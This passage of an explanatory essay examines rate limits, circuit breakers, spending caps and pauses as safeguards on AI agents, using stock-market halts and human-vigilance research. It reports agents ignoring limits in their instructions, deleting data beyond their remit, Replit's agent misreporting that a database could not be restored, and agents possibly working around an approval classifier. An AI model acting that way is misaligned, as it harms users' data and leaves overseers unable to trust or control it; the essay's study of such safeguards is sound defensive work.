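Customers can also choose earlier measures, one of which stops the most expensive resources about four days before the project would reach its limit. If one of those resources is reserved capacity for a customized AI model, AWS deletes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the customer has to train it again. A company that turned on this setting to save money could lose a model unexpectedly if it hadn't read the details.

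### Many agents, and attackers

When each agent has its own limit, the total allowed grows with the number of agents. If 1,000 copies of an agent misread the same instruction and each can send 140 refunds in 20 minutes, the company loses $700,000 on 140,000 refunds. A shared bucket with *b* = 200 and *r* = 60 a minute would allow at most 1,400 refunds in that time, or $7,000. The company should keep the individual limits as well, so that one faulty agent can't use up everyone's permits.

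EC2's limits apply to a customer's whole account, whichever tool sends the requests. But they apply separately in each region, so agents with access to ten regions have ten separate limits. In May, AWS (2026) announced a service that lets agents pay for things themselves, with a spending limit for each session. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in August. Agents could still spend $500 across fifty sessions with a $10 limit each, so the customer also has to limit total spending.

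Stripe's load shedders reject less important requests when the system as a whole is under strain, whichever customer sent them. Stripe might reserve 20% of its capacity for essential requests, such as charging a card, and reject non-essential requests that exceed the remaining 80%. A company could similarly pause its least important agents when the total number of changes across its systems jumped.

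Outside attackers won't limit their own agents, but their targets can slow them down. *Rate Limiting, Cells, and GCRA*, a guide for programmers, gives limits on wrong passwords and login codes as examples. Suppose a login needs a six-digit code that keeps changing, so each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. An attacker making 100 guesses a second gets in after less than three hours on average, but a limit of five guesses an hour raises the average to about 23 years. The service should count wrong guesses for each account rather than for each internet address, because an attacker can send them from thousands of addresses.

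These limits don't stop an attacker who already has a working key or exploit, but a limit on reading files could slow the theft that follows. If the accounting firm limited each login to the clerk's old pace of 120 client folders an hour, copying all 720 would take about six hours.

| Failure | Main safeguards | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Many small actions by one agent | Rate limit and circuit breaker | A limited number of actions, or mistakes made at the normal pace |
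| One large action | Delayed deletion, backups held elsewhere, narrow keys | Harm nobody notices in time, or work done since the last backup |
| One bad change to many items | Staged release | Damage to the first group |
| Many agents, each under its own limit | Shared limit and shared breaker | Actions up to the shared limit |
| An agent stuck in an expensive loop | Spending cap | Costs that arise before the cap takes effect |
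| An outside attacker | Limits on logins and file access at the target, narrow keys | Attacks that need only one request |

### Where the limit has to sit

The limit has to be in the service that carries out the action, or in something that every request must pass through. An agent can lose or disregard a limit written in its instructions, as OpenClaw and Replit's agent did. The limit must also cover every route to the action, including the API, which Railway's grace period once left out. An agent's key shouldn't let the agent raise its own limit.

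On 1 December 2026, AWS announced several controls that work outside the agent. One, Bedrock Gateway, lets administrators set a dollar limit for each user, group or role. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that once spending hits the limit, requests stop before they reach an AI model, and that AWS records every change to a limit. But Kelly's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026) reports that administrators can block further spending at that point. If an administrator has to act first, the limit works only as an alert. Bedrock Gateway was still in a preview open to only some customers.

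AWS also plans to give every agent its own identity and login details, which would help companies tell an agent's requests from those of an ordinary script. KBY Technologies notes that an agent with a broad role can do everything that role permits, so a separate identity would not make broad access safer.

Another preview, AWS Greenlight, lets companies write rules for their agents in ordinary language, then converts these into formal rules and enforces them. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that AWS uses mathematical proofs to show that agents will stay within these rules. He contrasts this with having a person approve every critical decision, which many users feel defeats the purpose of automation.

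A proof can show that an agent will follow a rule, but not that the rule matches what the company meant. If the accounting firm writes "never delete client folders", somebody still has to define a client folder. The definition might cover everything in the "Clients" directory and miss the contracts that an employee saved under "Misc". The firm could look for such gaps by letting the agent work on a copy of the drive.

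The firm can also protect itself without knowing which rule or key is faulty. If a circuit breaker stops the agent after 30 deletions and the drive waits 30 days before erasing anything, the agent can remove only a few folders, and the staff can restore them. But somebody has to notice within 30 days that the folders are missing, and nobody might look for a contract from 2019 until the next audit.

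## Do pauses work, and can people use the time?

Stock and futures exchanges have paused automated trading for decades, and one five-second pause may have ended a crash. The pause could work because many traders and their programs were ready to buy as soon as trading resumed. But a company that pauses an agent often has only one busy employee to work out what happened, and tests suggest that such people miss most dangerous requests.

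### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

At about 2:45 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was down about 9% for the day. Within minutes it regained much of the loss. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, jointly published the official findings in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

According to the findings, an investment fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 index of American shares. The fund set a program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This worked as long as high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in about 20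 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. The software pauses trading when it detects a chain of these sales. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

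CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what prices would have done without it. But the fund's program kept selling for several minutes after prices turned, so the recovery didn't come from the program stopping. The high-speed programs probably wouldn't have slowed down on their own, since Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-speed traders' pattern of trading didn't change when prices fell.

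The pause covered only futures. Stock trading continued because the stock exchanges' own circuit breaker triggered only if the Dow fell 10%. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, notes that 14% of securities fell by 10% or more from their prices at 2:40, some to one cent.

### Limits that go out of date

The first new rule came in June 2010. It required exchanges to halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. The halt came only after the wild trades had happened. Exchanges later replaced this rule with price bands, which reject any trade priced too far from the stock's average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses. A band can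 therefore block one absurd trade while ordinary trading continues.

Other limits check an order before it reaches the market. CME Group checks the order's size and price and the trader's credit. Knight Capital also had a limit in 2012, but had not connected it to its order router.

Exchanges have had more trouble choosing a threshold for halting the whole market. In January 1997 they set the first threshold at a 350-point fall in the Dow, then about 5.4%. Share prices then rose, so by October 350 points was only 4.5%. On 27 October the breaker halted trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second breaker closed the market for the day.

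SEC staff concluded that neither the size of the fall nor the supply of buyers had justified a halt. In percentage terms, the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds, and after the flash crash they lowered them to 7%, 13% and 20%.

A company's limits on its agents can become outdated in the same way. If the accounting firm grows from 720 clients to 7,000, the 30 deletions that open its breaker may happen on an ordinary day, and the administrator will be tempted to switch the breaker off.

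### When a halt makes traders hurry

China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. If the main index moved 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market would close for the day. The index fell 5% at 1:12 that afternoon. About six minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7% and the market closed. It closed early again on 7 January, and regulators dropped the rule after four trading days.

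One explanation is that the halts themselves encouraged selling. A trader who expects a halt knows she won't be able to sell during it, so she sells now, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and worries other traders. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. As the price approached the threshold for a halt, the breaker made the price much more volatile, sharply increased trading, and made large falls more likely relative to large rises. These changes made a halt more likely. Data from real markets supported these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, where Chen works, the breaker also generally lowered prices in the model.

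China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. This may have made things worse, because after the first halt traders knew that the closure was near. American exchanges had suspected the same problem in 1997.

Studies of the Chinese halts disagree. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that they failed to stabilize the market and contributed to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. The halts occurred on only two days, so the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of the bad news that started the selling.

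### Four halts in March 2020

American stock exchanges had a larger test of pauses at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when the S&P 500 fell far enough to halt trading four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
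| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. Quoted prices became steadier after each halt, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. The group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly because prices kept falling after the halt and stopped at levels unrelated to the thresholds. This is a weak test because the magnet effect concerns trading before a halt. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the market's opening, which left little earlier trading to study.

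The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, looked at individual trades and found better evidence. Traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts instead of rushing to trade, and selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports a more mixed result. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen most.

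The American trading halts during the pandemic probably helped a little, though that assessment comes from the exchanges, which were judging their own rule. The halts didn't stop the fall, which is unsurprising because the pandemic had made many companies less valuable. In the flash crash, almost nothing about the companies had changed. A pause seems to help most when the price movement is a mistake, which is encouraging for the use of pauses on agents that are making mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folders.

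### Which findings apply to agents

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the magnet effect, in which traders hurry because they fear they will be unable to trade later. An agent that tidies a drive owns nothing that loses value while it waits, so there is no direct reason to expect it to rush in the same way.

An attacker has a reason to hurry. If a thief knows that a breaker will stop him after 30 files, he will copy the 30 most valuable first. Employees may hurry too, pushing a risky change through at 4:30 because the company pauses all its agents at five. It is less clear whether an agent would hurry if its training rewarded finished tasks and it was told that a halt was coming. To test this, researchers could give many agents the same task, tell half that a breaker is about to stop them, and compare how many checks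 each group skips.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests one remedy if agents did hurry. In its model, the magnet effect is weaker when volatility, rather than a particular price, triggers the halt. A company could similarly stop an agent when its pace changes suddenly, as well as when it reaches a fixed count.

A halt has to cover every connected system. In 2010, some stocks kept falling despite a halt that didn't cover them. In March 2020, CME Group still halted its futures by hand, after its staff heard about each stock halt on a conference call. Each time, this took about a minute, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded across the four gaps. An agent can do a lot in a minute, so a breaker on the shared drive should also stop the agent's access to email.

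The most important difference between the five-second trading pause in 2010 and a pause in an agent's task is who uses the time. In 2010, many traders and programs already had an idea of what the contracts were worth, so they could use the pause to place orders without anyone writing or reading an incident report. When an agent stops halfway through a task, no such group is ready to correct its mistake, and a person has to find out what the agent was doing and decide what to do next.

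### Taking over from a machine

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in cars that partly drive themselves. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or tablet, and faster if they had already been through another takeover.

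Many of those studies involved an emergency, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 26 drivers take over when they felt ready. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, so a company that allowed only the average time would give many of them too little.

Even 26 seconds is short compared with the time people need to understand a computer failure. A driver can see the road and already knows how to steer and brake, while the engineers who dealt with the AWS outage in October 2025 needed 50 minutes to identify its cause. But a car keeps moving while the driver gets ready. If an agent has really stopped, a slow takeover delays the work but does no further damage, which is the best argument for pausing it automatically instead of asking someone to watch it and intervene.

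People are also bad at watching for rare events. *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (Mackworth, 1948) reports an experiment in which volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, it moved two steps, and they had to press a key. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. One movement in 150 was a double step. Dangerous requests from a good agent are presumably much rarer, so the person watching has even less to keep her alert.

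In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people to deal with whatever the machine can't handle. But people who no longer do the routine work get less practice, so their skills are weakest when they have to take over.

### How closely people check agents

Coding tools often ask users to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

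A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9%. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. In each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

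| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands that testers stopped | 13.6% |
| The same, early in a session | About 17% |
| The same, after at least 50 earlier requests | About 5% |
| Dangerous commands that Anthropic's automatic check stopped | 89% |

The fall from 17% to 5% fits Mackworth's result. Both figures may understate how careful people are, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published these results to explain why the automatic check, called auto mode, was becoming the default. Still, the testers would have to be several times more careful on their own projects to be a strong safeguard.

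Adding a person to the automatic check would have helped very little. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those.

In the ROGUE-AI experiments, by contrast, confirmation prevented all harm because a simulated user approved only the actions requested in the task. Those experiments show what a perfect approver could achieve, but a tired person might stop only one in 20 dangerous commands.

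Many users no longer check individual actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything.

However, people pay attention to some requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may want a different design without having noticed any danger, but they have at least read the plan. One plan is also easier to judge than 50 separate commands.

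Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user). Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show how many interruptions prevented harm. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions can therefore result from a better agent or a less careful user.

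The same study weakens an earlier reason for optimism about agents that stop to ask. According to Anthropic's summary, the agent asks questions more than twice as often as people interrupt it on the hardest tasks. The main text instead reports that the agent asks more than twice as many questions on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, which is a different claim, though both could be true.

Watching also gets harder with several agents. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. If he divided his time equally among four sessions, he would have about a one-in-four chance of looking at the right one when something went wrong. Even then, he might have only seconds to step in, since PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds.

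### What pausing costs

A pause that catches mistakes will also interrupt some ordinary work. Anthropic measured this for auto mode, which checks actions in two stages. The first, a quick check, blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second rechecks whatever the first flagged, and it reduced the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%. But together the two stages missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

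If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% means that the check raises about 40 false alarms for every 10,000 actions, with an 83% chance of catching the dangerous one. If each alarm stopped the agent and called a person, that person would probably start dismissing alarms within days.

Anthropic reduces the disruption from false alarms by telling the agent why an action was blocked and letting it look for a safer way. The agent stops for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, so an agent trying to get around the check also gets several more attempts. Anthropic instructs the agent not to do that, but the agent may not comply. A company might accept that risk for code it can restore, but not for live customer data.

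Pauses also slow work down. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode in companies complete about 25% more code changes, though some of that difference may come from who chose to use it. But an agent working overnight can lose the whole night to its first question if nobody answers until morning.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a company's payroll to a new system and has already switched off the old one when a circuit breaker stops it. If nobody restarts the agent before payday, the staff don't get paid. Alexey Grigorev's loss at DataTalks.Club also followed an interruption. Stopping the agent was reasonable, but somebody then had to clean up late in the evening, and the clean-up caused the loss.

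During an attack, a pause can help the attacker. The PaperCut attacker took over some networks within minutes of getting in. If a defensive agent needs approval to disconnect a server, the approval may come too late. An attacker might even trigger a company's breaker to stop the agents that install patches. While a company's other agents are paused, its defensive agents should therefore still be able to take any reversible steps that the company lets them take without approval.

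### Pausing only for dangerous actions

Most of these drawbacks would shrink if limits applied only to irreversible or unusual actions. Auto mode works roughly this way. It lets an agent read files and edit its own project freely, but checks actions that could do more damage. In one of Anthropic's examples, which resembles the accounting firm's problem, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program's code), and the agent tried to delete the shared copies. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer.

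Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would take about 40 irreversible ones, which a person could check in 40 minutes at a minute each. For a company with 1,000 such agents, the same checks would need about 83 people working full time. Large companies would still have to automate most of the checking and have people check only the worst cases.

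The 0.8% figure comes from an AI model that classified each action without access to the rest of the task, and the figure includes actions such as emailing a customer. More seriously, a latent defect can make an irreversible action look harmless. At PocketOS, a check based on the assumption that Railway's grace period also applied to deletions through the API would have allowed the deletion.

"Unusual" is also hard to define for an agent that has worked for only a week. It is safer to start with a short list of actions that always need approval, such as deleting backups or paying a new supplier, and add others after near misses. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It sells the agents, so it benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment with the testers supports the argument.

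### What a useful pause needs

First, the agent has to stop somewhere safe. If it is moving client folders to a new drive, it should copy each one, check the copy and only then delete the original. That way it can stop after any step without losing any files. An agent that stops halfway through sending 200 refunds also needs a record of which ones went out, or whoever restarts it will send some of them twice.

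The person who responds also needs a clear account of what happened. During the March 2020 halts, exchanges sent notices that gave the reason for the halt and the exact time trading would resume. The accounting firm's alert could be just as plain: the cleaning agent used the reporting tool's key to delete 30 client folders in five seconds, its instruction was "clean up the old files", and the drive will keep the folders until 4 January. Most of this should come from the drive's records. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he couldn't restore his database, so an agent's explanation is useful mainly as a list of things to check.

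Finally, somebody who is awake needs the authority to act. Nobody acted on Knight Capital's warning emails, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after an alert revealed the agents' message board. In March 2020, by contrast, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before prices reached the threshold for a halt, and kept it open until every stock was trading again.

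Practice seems to help. Traders were unsure about some rules during the first halt in 2020 but less so afterwards, and stocks reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test a year. The accounting firm could run its own test by letting an agent delete 30 dummy folders at six on a Friday evening. If nobody with permission to restart the agent answers until Monday, the firm shouldn't give the agent weekend work that can't safely wait until then.
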